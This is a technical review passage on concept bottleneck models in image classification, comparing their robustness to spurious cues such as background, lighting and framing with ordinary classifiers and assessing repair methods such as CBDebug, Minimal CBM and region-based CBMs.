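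Even when people can still see the evidence, a score may change because of lost detail or weaker features rather than a learned association, as in the red-wing example for lighting. Zhang and colleagues trained only on clean images, so they did not vary any correlation between image quality and a concept. CLIP's training data could contain such a correlation, but their experiment can't show whether it does.

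Most of the ten kinds of damage also have little to do with lighting. The six sensor faults treat all colour channels alike, and Zhang and colleagues designed them to imitate a faulty sensor, not a change in the light. Covering part of the picture hides evidence, as a crop can, but leaves the object's size and position unchanged. Gaussian noise and motion blur are common in photographs taken in dim light, but here the pictures stay bright.

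Fog changes brightness and contrast across the whole image. At its lowest severity on ImageNet, fog changed pixel values by roughly 19% of the full brightness range, compared with 12% for Gaussian noise at the middle severity. Yet the label-free CBM correctly classified 64% of the foggy images and only 40% of the noisy ones, which suggests that it tolerates broad changes in brightness better than fine-grained noise. But fog also hides detail, and even this light fog changed the top concept in 58% of images, so the result can't replace a test that changes only the exposure.

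## Comparing concept bottleneck models with ordinary classifiers

The faults described so far would matter less if ordinary classifiers had worse ones. An ordinary classifier can use the background, the lighting or anything else that predicted the class in training. One might hope that a CBM discards such cues when it reduces the image to concept scores.

### Birds on the wrong backgrounds

Koh and colleagues tested this in 2020 with TravelingBirds, a modified version of CUB. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of place. In the training images, each species had its own randomly chosen type of place, so black-billed cuckoos, for example, always appeared on forest paths. The researchers shuffled the places for the test images, where the cuckoos appeared in coffee shops instead.

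| Model | Species error, CUB | Species error, TravelingBirds | Concept error, CUB | Concept error, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The ordinary classifier was the most accurate model on CUB but the least accurate on TravelingBirds, by 13 to 15 points. The CBMs still misidentified the species in nearly half of the TravelingBirds images, and their concept error doubled to 7%. That is high, because always answering "absent" would give an error of only about 10%.

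Koh and colleagues explain the CBMs' advantage by the fact that species share concepts. They had kept only concepts present in at least 10 of the 200 species, so birds with black wings, say, appear in at least 10 types of place. If all species are equally common, the correlation between a concept that $m$ species have and any one of those species' backgrounds is

$$\sqrt{\frac{200-m}{199\,m}}.$$

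The correlation is 1 between a species and its own background, where $m = 1$, but only 0.31 for a concept shared by 10 species.

This makes the background a weaker cue for each concept but doesn't remove the cue. In the training images, the type of place determines the species, and the species determines all 112 class-level labels. A concept predictor that memorised every type of place where black-winged birds appear would make no mistakes on that concept in training. It would have to learn ten or more types of place for one concept, which is harder than learning one for each species. The doubled concept errors suggest that the CBMs still learned some of these associations.

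The experiment also doesn't establish whether the bottleneck itself made the CBMs more robust to new backgrounds, because only the CBMs, and not the ordinary classifier, learned from concept labels. On CUB, Koh and colleagues also trained a classifier that predicted the concepts as a side task, without a bottleneck, and it had the lowest species error of all the models, at 16.2%. Their TravelingBirds results don't include this model. If learning the concepts is enough to make a network rely on the bird, this model might have classified birds on new backgrounds as well as the CBMs did.

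### When the concepts are tied to the cue

Koh and colleagues call TravelingBirds a toy experiment. They say a CBM can be more robust than an ordinary classifier when the artefact in the training data is more strongly correlated with the class than with the concepts, and they don't expect an arbitrary list of concepts to help.

A made-up case shows why. Four equally common species differ in two concepts:

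- Species A has red wings and a long beak.
- Species B has red wings and a short beak.
- Species C has plain wings and a long beak.
- Species D has plain wings and a short beak.

The model has to sort the birds into two groups. Two of the species appear at sea in 90% of their training photographs, and the other two appear on land in 90% of theirs. The table shows how often one could guess the right answer in training from the background alone.

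| Species in the first group | Species mostly at sea | Group from background | "Red wing" from background | "Long beak" from background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | A and D | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| A and B | A and B | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| A and D | A and B | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Suppose a model uses the background for anything the background predicts with 90% accuracy, and otherwise judges the bird itself without error. Suppose also that the CBM's label predictor combines the two concepts by the correct rule. The test photographs swap land and sea, so the background is right only 10% of the time.

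In the first row, the background isn't correlated with either concept, so the CBM's accuracy stays at 100% while the ordinary classifier's drops to 10%. In the second, the group is the birds with red wings, so both models learn the same shortcut and drop to 10%. In the third, the bottleneck creates a weakness that the ordinary classifier doesn't have. The background isn't correlated with the group, so the ordinary classifier gets everything right, but the CBM learns to detect red wings from the sea, gets that concept wrong 90% of the time, and puts the bird in the wrong group just as often.

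Real models rarely rely so completely on one cue, but the effect should be in the same direction. Lighting could easily produce the results in the second or third row. If red looks vivid only in good light, and annotators mark "red wing" mainly when they can see the color well, the concept label may correlate with brightness more strongly than the species label does.

The list of concepts can also include the spurious cue itself. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports that a linear CBM relied on background concepts in its vocabulary when it classified Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water. Such a model can score every concept correctly, including water, and still misclassify a duck on a lawn.

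### Stricter and looser bottlenecks

Researchers have since used TravelingBirds to compare different kinds of CBM. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) used it in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* to test their own design, MixCEM. Like a CEM, MixCEM represents each concept by vectors, but these have a fixed part and a part that depends on the image. The model shrinks the image-dependent part when its prediction of the concept is uncertain, since uncertainty often signals an unusual image.

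With the full list of concepts, plain CBMs and probabilistic CBMs classified the birds on shuffled backgrounds better than MixCEM did. The researchers think this is because these models pass on the same fixed representation of a concept for every image, which can carry little information about the background. A hybrid CBM also beat MixCEM, which fits that explanation less well, because hybrid CBMs have extra scores that aren't tied to any concept and could encode the background.

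When the models had only part of the concept list, MixCEM did best. On ordinary CUB photographs, a plain CBM with all 112 concepts was about as accurate as an ordinary classifier (71.0% against 71.2%), but with a random quarter of the concepts its accuracy fell to 56.5%. If the list is too short, a strict bottleneck can lose more accuracy from the missing concepts than it gains by blocking the background.

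If a person corrects every concept in a plain CBM, and each correction sets the concept's score to a fixed value, the label predictor receives no information from the image. Background, noise and lighting then can't affect the class. In the experiments, a plain CBM's accuracy on noisy images rose to its accuracy on clean ones once all the concepts were corrected. A CEM's didn't, because its vectors still depend on the image after a correction. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this "leakage poisoning". The plain CBM's guarantee requires someone who can see all the concepts, so it is of little help when the picture is too dark or the bird is partly outside the frame.

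An additional test compared MixCEM with other designs on rescaled and rotated images, and is one of the few CBM experiments that involve scale. MixCEM generally did better than the other designs after corrections. But the test transformed whole images and measured class accuracy, so it doesn't show how the concept scores changed with a smaller bird.

### Moving the latent code and flipping concepts

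*Interpretable but Fragile?* (September 2026) compares a CBM with an ordinary classifier under more controlled changes. Zhang and colleagues used image generators, which turn a list of random numbers $z$, called the latent code, into a picture $G(z)$. They inserted a small network into the middle of each generator to translate its internal features into named concepts and back, which allowed two kinds of change.

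The first method adds a small random vector $\delta$ to the latent code $z$ to produce the picture $G(z+\delta)$, where $\epsilon$ limits the length of $\delta$. The second method picks $\tau$ concepts at random and switches each one from present to absent, or the reverse, before the generator finishes the picture.

The main measure is the prediction flip rate, the share of pictures whose predicted class changes:

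$$\text{PFR}(f) = P\big[f(x) \neq f(\tilde{x})\big],$$

where $x$ is the original picture and $\tilde{x}$ the changed one.

The ordinary classifier and the post-hoc CBM used the same pretrained ResNet-50 network. The researchers kept only pictures on which the two models initially agreed, then drew five random sets of 200 and tested both models on each. The table gives the results for CUB, where the generator had 15 concepts. The last column shows the p-value corrected for nine comparisons.

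| Change | Ordinary classifier, predictions flipped | CBM, predictions flipped | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent move, 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 0.098 |
| Latent move, 0.1 | 42.2% | 46.6% | 0.086 |
| Latent move, 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 0.098 |
| Latent move, 0.5 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 0.098 |
| Latent move, 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 0.098 |
| 1 concept flipped | 42.7% | 45.0% | 0.098 |
| 2 concepts flipped | 58.4% | 60.9% | 0.073 |
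| 5 concepts flipped | 77.7% | 80.1% | 0.032 |
| 10 concepts flipped | 90.0% | 90.4% | 0.098 |

The CBM's predictions flipped more often at every budget, but only the difference at five flipped concepts is significant after the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, the next by eight, and so on. That difference isn't the largest in the table, but it passed because it varied least, relative to its size, between the five sets of pictures. The sets could also overlap, and the models weren't retrained for each set, so the p-values are weak evidence of whether another CBM would behave the same way.

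A changed prediction isn't necessarily a mistake. If ten of a bird's fifteen concepts change, it probably should look like another species, and a model whose prediction stayed the same would not be using that evidence. The latent moves have the same problem, since the largest one changed about four of the fifteen concepts on average. They may alter pose, colour and background at once, so they can't isolate lighting, framing or scale.

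The second dataset, RIVAL-10, has ten easily distinguished classes, such as cars and birds, and 18 concepts. Both models' predictions rarely changed. Even with ten concepts flipped, the ordinary classifier changed 6.2% of its predictions and the CBM changed 6.1%. To make the task harder, the researchers added ten classes that were either similar or dissimilar to the original ones. The table shows the flip rates for a latent move of 0.5.

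| Classes | Pretrained network | Ordinary classifier | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten | ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ten dissimilar classes added | ResNet-50 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Ten similar classes added | ResNet-50 | 9.9% | 7.4% |
| Ten dissimilar classes added | DenseNet-161 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Ten similar classes added | DenseNet-161 | 9.1% | 12.2% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck is especially useful when classes are similar, if the concepts are well chosen. The third row supports this, but the last row shows the opposite with a different network. CUB doesn't support it either, since its 200 bird species are very similar and the CBM did slightly worse there. Fifteen concepts may be too few for that many species.

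The results also varied with vocabulary size, but not in a consistent direction. When ten concepts were flipped, the CBM was marginally more stable than the ordinary classifier in the 27-concept vocabulary (9.3% against 9.4%) and less stable in the 36-concept one (3.1% against 2.7%). Rates for different vocabularies are hard to compare because ten flips change more than a third of 27 concepts but just over a quarter of 36.

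The researchers also used randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. If one answer wins by a wide enough margin, the method guarantees, with high confidence, that no change below a certain size can overturn it. For latent moves, the guaranteed size is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of the two most common answers, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into standard deviations. On CUB with $\sigma = 0.1$, the average guarantee was 0.103 for the ordinary classifier and 0.092 for the CBM. For concept flips, neither model had much of a guarantee. Fewer than one picture in a hundred was certain to keep its class after even a single flip.

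Studies that search for the most damaging change to an image reach different conclusions about whether a bottleneck improves robustness. This is largely because some evaluate the class prediction and others the concept scores, and because their attacks differ in type and strength.

Zhang and colleagues tested only generated pictures and only post-hoc CBMs with a frozen encoder. They also required the two models to agree at the start, which excluded every picture on which the bottleneck had already changed the answer. Their results are good evidence against the idea that any bottleneck makes a classifier more stable, but much weaker evidence that bottlenecks make classifiers less stable.

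### What theory says about the concept list

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, try to work out when a list of concepts should help. They consider a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings and compare it with one that receives only the embedding's projections onto concept directions. Let $d$ be the number of dimensions in the embedding, $|C|$ the number of concepts and $n$ the number of training examples. If the embeddings spread equally in all directions, their first theorem gives the concept model's expected error as

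$$R_C = \left(1 - \frac{n(d-|C|)}{(d+2)(d-1)}\right)R_b + n\left(\frac{1}{d} + \frac{d-n}{(d+2)(d-1)}\right)\varepsilon,$$

where $R_b$ is the error of the classifier without concepts. The term $\varepsilon$ measures the part of the correct rule that the concepts can't express. A short list lowers the first term, but leaving out something relevant raises the second.

The formula matches a procedure that fits a classifier to the whole embedding and then discards everything outside the concept directions, which is not quite how a CBM works. For example, suppose the embedding is two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and both the correct answer and the only concept are $x_1$. With one training example, the formula gives the concept model an error that is 75% of the baseline's. But a model fitted to the concept score would learn the rule exactly from that example and make no errors. The formula's general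 lesson still holds for a real CBM, in that a short list of relevant concepts helps most when data are scarce, and missing concepts become the main problem when data are plentiful.

Their experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, is consistent with this. Lists of fewer than 100 concepts worked better with few training examples, and lists of more than 200 worked better with many. The training and test images came from the same distribution, so the experiment tests how efficiently the models learn, not whether they rely on spurious correlations.

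A second theorem deals with spurious correlation directly. Suppose that confounders such as "indoor" and "outdoor" correspond to directions $z_1, \dots, z_k$ in the embedding. For a model with one concept direction $c$, the theorem says that

$$\lVert \text{Bias} \rVert \propto \sqrt{\langle c, z_1\rangle^2 + \dots + \langle c, z_k\rangle^2}.$$

The bias disappears if the concept's direction is perpendicular to all of the confounders. This is a geometric version of Koh and colleagues' condition, but it is harder to satisfy in practice than in theory. CLIP's embeddings don't spread equally in all directions, so two perpendicular directions can still give correlated scores. The theory also takes the concept directions as given, but a CBM that learns "red wing" from photographs taken mostly in sunshine may learn a direction that partly encodes sunshine.

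Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar trained models to tell cats from dogs on 1,700 images from MetaShift, a dataset that groups everyday photographs by context. Most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, and the researchers varied how strong this imbalance was. The concept bottleneck model used concepts from GPT-4, which CLIP scored. It was more accurate than a linear classifier on the full CLIP embedding, and its lead grew with the imbalance.

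In this experiment, the researchers had checked by hand that the concept list contained nothing about the environment. The concept model therefore benefited from human knowledge of the spurious cue, while the ordinary classifier did not. A fairer comparison would use an ordinary classifier trained after removing the "indoor" and "outdoor" directions from the embedding. Without that comparison, the result is clearer evidence for the value of a well-chosen list than for that of a bottleneck.

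Another 12 tests showed an animal or vehicle in a new context, such as dogs next to shelves after training on dogs in boats. The concept model scored higher in all 12, usually by more than 10 points and once by more than 50. But each test contained only one of the two classes. A model that answered "dog" more often would score higher on pictures of dogs even if it were no better at telling them from cats. Testing both classes would show whether this explains the higher scores.

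### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

The concept bottleneck model (CBM) and the ordinary classifier need the same pretrained network, because changing the network reversed the result for similar classes in Zhang and colleagues' study. They also need similar capacity. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues handled this well by giving their ordinary classifier the same architecture as a hybrid CBM and switching off the concept training.

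Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) have concept labels as well as a bottleneck, so the comparison should include a classifier that learns the concepts as a side task but has no bottleneck. If that classifier does as well as the CBM, the labels explain the CBM's gain over an ordinary classifier. If researchers use their knowledge of the spurious cue to remove background concepts from one model's list, they should remove the corresponding information from the other model too. Both models should be tuned on validation images that still contain the spurious correlation, since tuning on images with shuffled backgrounds would reveal which cue to avoid.

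Both models should be trained on the same images, so that the spurious correlation is equally strong for each. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), an ordinary linear classifier was trained on CLIP embeddings of Waterbirds. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background fell from 57.1% to 31.3% when the share of training birds on their usual background rose from 95% to 100%. A five-point difference in that share could therefore outweigh any effect of the bottleneck. Post-hoc CBMs are harder to compare fairly when their concept examples come from another dataset, because the change between datasets affects only the CBM.

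A comparison for lighting could copy the design of TravelingBirds. An auditor could give each species one of ten exposure levels in training and shuffle the levels for the test, using only levels at which people can still see the concepts. Before training, the auditor should calculate how well exposure predicts the species and each concept. The experiment is worth running twice, first with exposure tied mainly to the species and then with it tied mainly to a few concepts. If the CBM is more accurate than the ordinary classifier in the first run but less accurate in the second, the choice of concepts matters more than the bottleneck. The same design would work for object size or position in the frame.

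## Correcting concepts that follow the wrong cue

Many repairs change only one of a CBM's two functions, either the one that predicts concepts from the image or the one that predicts the class from those concepts. If the label predictor identifies ducks by the concept "water", the "water" score may be correct, and the remedy is to change the label predictor's weights. If the "webbed feet" score is itself based on water in the image, changing those weights doesn't change the score. Class accuracy can improve in both cases, so it can't show on its own that a concept has been repaired.

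### Removing an undesired concept

The simplest fix sets an unwanted concept's weights in the label predictor to zero. It often fails because the remaining concepts still contain information about the cue. Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024), in *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, built a post-hoc CBM for Waterbirds from CLIP and 112 bird attributes, none of which described the background. They then trained a classifier to predict from the concept scores whether the bird was over land or water, and it was right 72.8% of the time. For a CBM trained on human concept labels, accuracy was 53.0%, close to chance. CLIP may have learned to associate seabirds' features with the sea, or continuous scores may leak more information about the background than yes-or-no ones. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the two models differed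 in both respects.

Deleting a concept also leaves the label predictor with weights it learned while that concept was available. A model that relied mostly on backgrounds then has little information left for classification.

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) therefore follow deletion with a retraining method called CBDebug. A person marks the concepts that look spurious for the task. The CBM's scores for those concepts then record how strongly the cue appears in each training image $i$, denoted $v_i$, so nobody has to label images.

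The next step gives each image a weight. CBDebug makes a copy of the data with the class labels shuffled, which breaks any link between class and cue. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability $\eta(y_i, v_i)$ that a pair comes from the shuffled copy, and sets

$$u_i = \frac{\eta(y_i,v_i)}{1-\eta(y_i,v_i)}.$$

With an ideal classifier, the weight equals $p(y)\,p(v)/p(y,v)$. It is high when the class and the cue occur together less often than they would by chance, as with a waterbird on a land background. The table compares the average weights for one participant's choices on Waterbirds with the weights from this formula, which would make bird and background independent.

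| Group | Training images | Weight needed | Weight from CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird over land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Landbird over water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird over land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird over water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 0.6 |

The weights reduce the correlation between bird type and background but don't remove it. Before weighting, 95% of landbirds and 5% of waterbirds were over land. After weighting, the shares are about 88% and 39%. They would be equal if bird type and background were independent. Part of the remaining correlation is probably due to concept scores capturing the background imperfectly.

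CBDebug then alters some images, mostly those with low weights, by mixing in a marked concept while keeping the class label. For example, it may blend an image of a waterbird over water with an image of bamboo. Finally, it retrains the model on the weighted and altered images.

Enouen and Galhotra tested this on a post-hoc CBM and on PIP-Net, which uses typical image patches as concepts. Six computer science students marked the concepts, and GPT-3.5 marked them in a second experiment. The table gives worst-group accuracy, except for ISIC, a collection of skin lesion images with artefacts such as rulers and ink marks. For ISIC, it gives AUC as a percentage, where random guessing scores 50.

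| Model and dataset | Marked by | Original | Deletion only | Deletion and ordinary retraining | Weights only | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | People | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 74.2 | 79.4 |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | People | 52.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| Post-hoc, Waterbirds | People | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 55.6 | 51.9 |
| Post-hoc, MetaShift | People | 84.5 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 87.3 | 89.3 |
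| Post-hoc, Waterbirds | GPT-3.5 | 25.8 | 2.5 | 38.0 | 61.9 | 58.3 |
| Post-hoc, MetaShift | GPT-3.5 | 84.5 | 79.6 | 83.0 | 84.1 | 87.5 |
| Post-hoc, CelebA | GPT-3.5 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 22.2 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| Post-hoc, ISIC | GPT-3.5 | 39.3 | 41.7 | 37.7 | 52.6 | 58.0 |

CBDebug beat the original model in every row, while deletion alone made the post-hoc CBM worse in every row but ISIC. The size of the gain is uncertain. When people marked the concepts, the post-hoc CBM's results on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 16 points, so we can't tell from the table whether altering the images helped or hurt there. On CelebA, where gender is the spurious cue for hair colour, average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

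Ordinary retraining did poorly partly because the concept bank contained substitutes for the spurious concepts. On Waterbirds, a retrained model that no longer had "beach", "sea", "harbor" and "lake" among its top concepts relied on "water" instead. On MetaShift, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase". It therefore makes sense to search the whole bank for related concepts, not only those the model currently uses.

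CBDebug repaired only the label predictor of the post-hoc CBM. The encoder and concept layer stayed frozen, so every concept score was the same before and after. The repaired model identified waterbirds by concepts such as "orange nape", but the experiment doesn't show that the "orange nape" score depends on the nape, and Kim and colleagues' background test gives a reason to doubt that it does.

The weighting could also be applied to a concept predictor, with the concept label in place of $y$ and measured exposure or object size in place of $v$. In the red-wing example, the 1,000 training images include 450 bright and 50 dark pictures of red wings, and the reverse for other birds. The typical images would get a weight of 0.56 and the rare ones a weight of 5. Training would be noisier, because the weighted set is equivalent to about 360 equally weighted images by the usual formula, $(\sum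 u_i)^2/\sum u_i^2$. Weighting could not help if the training set had no dark pictures of red wings.

Removing images instead of concepts is cruder but can reduce the same kind of fault. *S²COPE* (2026) studies skin photographs in which coloured calibration patches mostly accompany benign lesions. Its concept generator found the patches without patch labels, but choosing which concepts to filter on required them. The filter caught 83.4% of the images with artefacts. Before filtering, inserting a patch made the model misclassify 74.9% of the malignant lesions it had previously got right. Retraining on the remaining images lowered this to 59.9%. This is a good before-and-after test, and it shows that most of the problem remained.

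Another option is to suppress the cue inside the encoder, before any concept score uses it. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) looks for directions that encode such cues in frozen vision models, without using labels for the cue, and reports that suppressing these directions substantially improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. In a CBM, this could remove cues that remain in the other concept scores after deletion, but it could also remove legitimate evidence encoded in the same direction.

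### Limiting what a score may encode

Almudévar and colleagues designed the Minimal CBM to meet their strict standard, under which a score contains no information about the image beyond its concept. For each training image, the model maximises

$$\log q(y\mid z) + \beta\sum_j \log q(c_j\mid z_j) - \gamma\sum_j D\big(p(z_j\mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j\mid c_j)\big).$$

The first term rewards predicting the class $y$ from the representation $z$, and the second rewards recovering each concept $c_j$ from its own part $z_j$. The training objective of a jointly trained CBM includes both. The third term requires $z_j$ to be predictable from the concept's true value alone. $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight the last two terms.

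The researchers use normal distributions with a variance of 1, so for a yes-or-no concept the penalty $D$ becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(m_j(x) - t_j\big)^2,$$

where $m_j(x)$ is the model's score and the target $t_j$ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Suppose two yellow breasts score 5 in sunshine and 2 at dusk. Both are correct, so an ordinary concept loss has little to object to. The new term adds penalties of 2 and 0.5 and pulls both scores towards 3, where they no longer reveal the light. Training also adds random noise to each score, which makes small remaining differences hard for the label predictor to use.

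To measure what remains, Almudévar and colleagues left some properties $N$ of the images off the concept list and computed

$$\frac{H(N\mid C) - H(N\mid C,Z)}{H(N)},$$

where $H$ is uncertainty. The ratio is the share of the uncertainty about $N$ that the representation removes beyond what the true concepts already reveal. In the table, "strict" refers to the highest $\gamma$.

| Dataset | Properties left off the list | Remaining, CBM | Remaining, strict Minimal CBM | Class accuracy, CBM | Class accuracy, strict Minimal CBM |
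|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (robot arm) | Horizontal axis | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | Wall and floor colour | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Other attributes | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | Other attributes | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | Other attributes | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the two synthetic datasets, the penalty removed all the information that wasn't on the concept list. Class accuracy collapsed because the listed concepts don't determine the class, and the other models had been using unlisted information to get it right. On photographs, the penalty removed much less and lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points. The low figures for CUB are weak evidence of robustness, because even an ordinary network kept only 3.8%. A concept accuracy of 96% suggests that all images of a species share the same concept labels. With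 such labels, the listed attributes nearly identify the species, so there is little else to learn about the unlisted ones.

The results were more encouraging for conditions irrelevant to the class. The ordinary CBM retained 7.4% of the information about the vertical axis in MPI3D and 20.6% about orientation in Shapes3D. The Minimal CBM retained none, even with the weakest penalty, and still classified 92.7% of MPI3D images and 100% of Shapes3D images correctly at that setting. Position and viewpoint are closely related to framing, so this is some of the most direct evidence that a CBM can learn to discard such a condition with little loss of accuracy. The tests did not include lighting.

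These conditions were not proxies for a concept label. When a condition and a concept are correlated in training, the penalty does not distinguish between them, because it compares the score only with the label. If every yellow breast is in a bright picture and every other breast is in a dark one, a detector that outputs 3 for bright pictures and −3 for dark ones incurs no penalty.

Counterexamples help, but not everywhere. If 10% of images break the pattern, the brightness detector pays a penalty of 18 on each of them, so a model that can see the breast has good reason to use it. When the breast is small or blurred, however, the score with the lowest expected penalty is the average target for similar images. If 90% of bright pictures show a yellow breast, that average is

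$$0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times (-3) = 2.4,$$

and in dark pictures it is −2.4. The penalty then teaches the model to guess from the light whenever the bird is hard to see.

On CUB with class-level labels, the species has the same role as the brightness. A model that recognises the species and looks up its attributes satisfies the third term perfectly, which is consistent with the Minimal CBM's failure to beat guessing on SUB's altered birds. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage as a concept's representation containing more information about the class, or about another concept, than the true concept label does. A lookup model can also avoid leakage under this definition, because the labels already contain that information.

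Darkened copies of the training images, with unchanged concept labels, would supply the missing combinations. The penalty would then apply to any difference in score between the two versions. None of these studies tried this, although it follows directly from the matched pairs that a lighting audit already requires. People would need to check the copies in the same way, because labelling a picture "yellow" when it is too dark to show colour would again teach the model to guess.

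### Constraining where the evidence comes from

Yan and colleagues argue that a map can peak on the right part while the score still depends on something else. Their model, EA-CBM, therefore adds an objective that acts on the score itself. Each concept has a map of local evidence, and the map's average is the concept's logit. During training, the method removes the named part from the image and, separately, removes similar areas elsewhere on the object. If $\Delta_{\text{part}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ are the resulting changes in the logit, it minimises

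$$s(\delta + \Delta_{\text{part}} - \Delta_{\text{other}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}s(\delta + \Delta_{\text{part}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}h(\Delta_{\text{other}}),$$

where $s(u) = \log(1+e^u)$, $\delta = 0.25$, and $h$ grows as $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ moves away from zero in either direction. The loss is low when removing the part lowers the score clearly and removing anything else leaves it alone. The last two terms prevent the model from creating a difference merely by raising its score when other areas are missing.

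EA-CBM's maps hit the annotated region more often than those of the best competing model on all six datasets with marked regions, by 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points. With concept labels and region masks on 5% of training images, it still led by 3.4 to 29.3 points, and its class accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of the fully annotated version. Yan and colleagues report that their removal tests also support the method. Those tests matter more than the maps, but they resemble the training. A model could learn to lower its "yellow breast" score whenever a blurred patch covers the breast, without relying more on yellow. Testing it on images in which the attribute has been changed, as in SUB, would expose this.

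*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) uses far fewer annotations. Its model has one attention map for each of 12 body parts, and each part-specific concept receives features only from its own part's map, so a "wing colour" score can't use the beak's features. The 19 concepts for overall size and shape use a separate map of the whole bird. With part positions marked on about 27 images (0.5% of the training set), the model gained roughly three-quarters as much pointing accuracy as it did with full annotation, and its classification accuracy stayed within a point of the fully supervised model's.

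The part features are kept separate, but the pixels that influence them are not. The features come from a frozen transformer (DINOv3), so those at the wing may already contain information about the head or the species. This might also be why better pointing reduced accuracy so little. The only way to check is to remove pixels from the image.

This design also needs a framing test, because it initially favors positions near the average for each part. On a grid of 32 by 32 patches, the initial weight of a position $d$ patches from the average is proportional to $e^{-d^2/50}$. A wing 15 patches away, nearly half the picture's width, starts with about 1% of the weight of an equally good match at the average position. Training can widen the range of favored positions, and a strong match can make up for a low initial weight, but failures seem most likely for birds near the edge.

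Other models cut the image into regions without part annotations. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) uses pretrained models to find and cut out regions that match likely concepts. Its CBM scores the concepts in each region separately, then adds up the regions' contributions to the class using learned attention weights. The paper tests this CBM on Waterbirds and on Pawrious, a set of generated dog images in which each of the two classes appears mostly in snow or mostly in jungle.

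| Model | Worst group, Waterbirds | Worst group, Pawrious |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 60.0% | 75.6% |
| Label-free CBM | 54.6% | 46.7% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| CBM with concept maps (SALF-CBM) | 65.1% | – |
| Region-based CBM | 72.0% | 87.4% |
| Classifier trained with group labels (GroupDRO) | 86.0% | 86.7% |

The regions explain only part of the gain. When Eisenberg and colleagues replaced them with a single region covering the whole image and kept the rest of the model, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 71.3% to 68.7%. The repaired model still used the background, since keeping only the foreground regions raised worst-group accuracy from 70.5% to 78.1% in a diagnostic on 1,000 images.

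Eisenberg and colleagues note that the approach can help when the cue and the object occupy different regions, as with a lake behind a duck but not the light on a duck's breast. EA-CBM and part-specific attention have the same limit, since all these methods control which region the evidence comes from but not which property of that region the score uses.

### Changing the input or the concept list

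A filter in front of the model can remove the effect of a condition, such as lighting, before the image reaches any concept predictor. *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) gave a CBM a first layer that turns a colour picture into a single-channel map of edges. The filter is based on a model of how materials reflect light, which makes the edges insensitive to how strong the light is. The CBM recognised people and cars from ten parts, such as "arm" and "wheel". The table gives class accuracy at medium severity.

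| Test images | Person, ordinary CBM | Person, with filter | Car, ordinary CBM | Car, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.3% | 87.4% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Brightness changed | 33.9% | 85.7% | 64.9% | 88.8% |
| Contrast changed | 33.0% | 85.6% | 52.2% | 87.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 35.2% | 75.2% | 70.0% | 81.7% |
| Shot noise | 34.3% | 65.5% | 42.1% | 74.6% |

The filter lowered accuracy on unaltered images by at most 2 points. The gain under changed brightness is very large but may overstate the filter's benefit. The ordinary CBM's accuracy for people was between 33% and 36% under all nine kinds of damage, from compression to snow, and such uniform figures suggest a general breakdown more than a separate sensitivity to each kind. The table also reports results only for classes, so it doesn't establish that the scores for concepts such as "arm" or "wheel" stayed the same.

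The filter did not solve the problem of framing. Keser and colleagues used the CBM to check the boxes drawn by an object detector, and without further training the CBM flagged only 1–13% of the incorrect boxes. Boxes that were shifted or too small were especially hard to judge, because a crop showing half a car may come from a detector's mistake or from a correct box around a partly hidden car.

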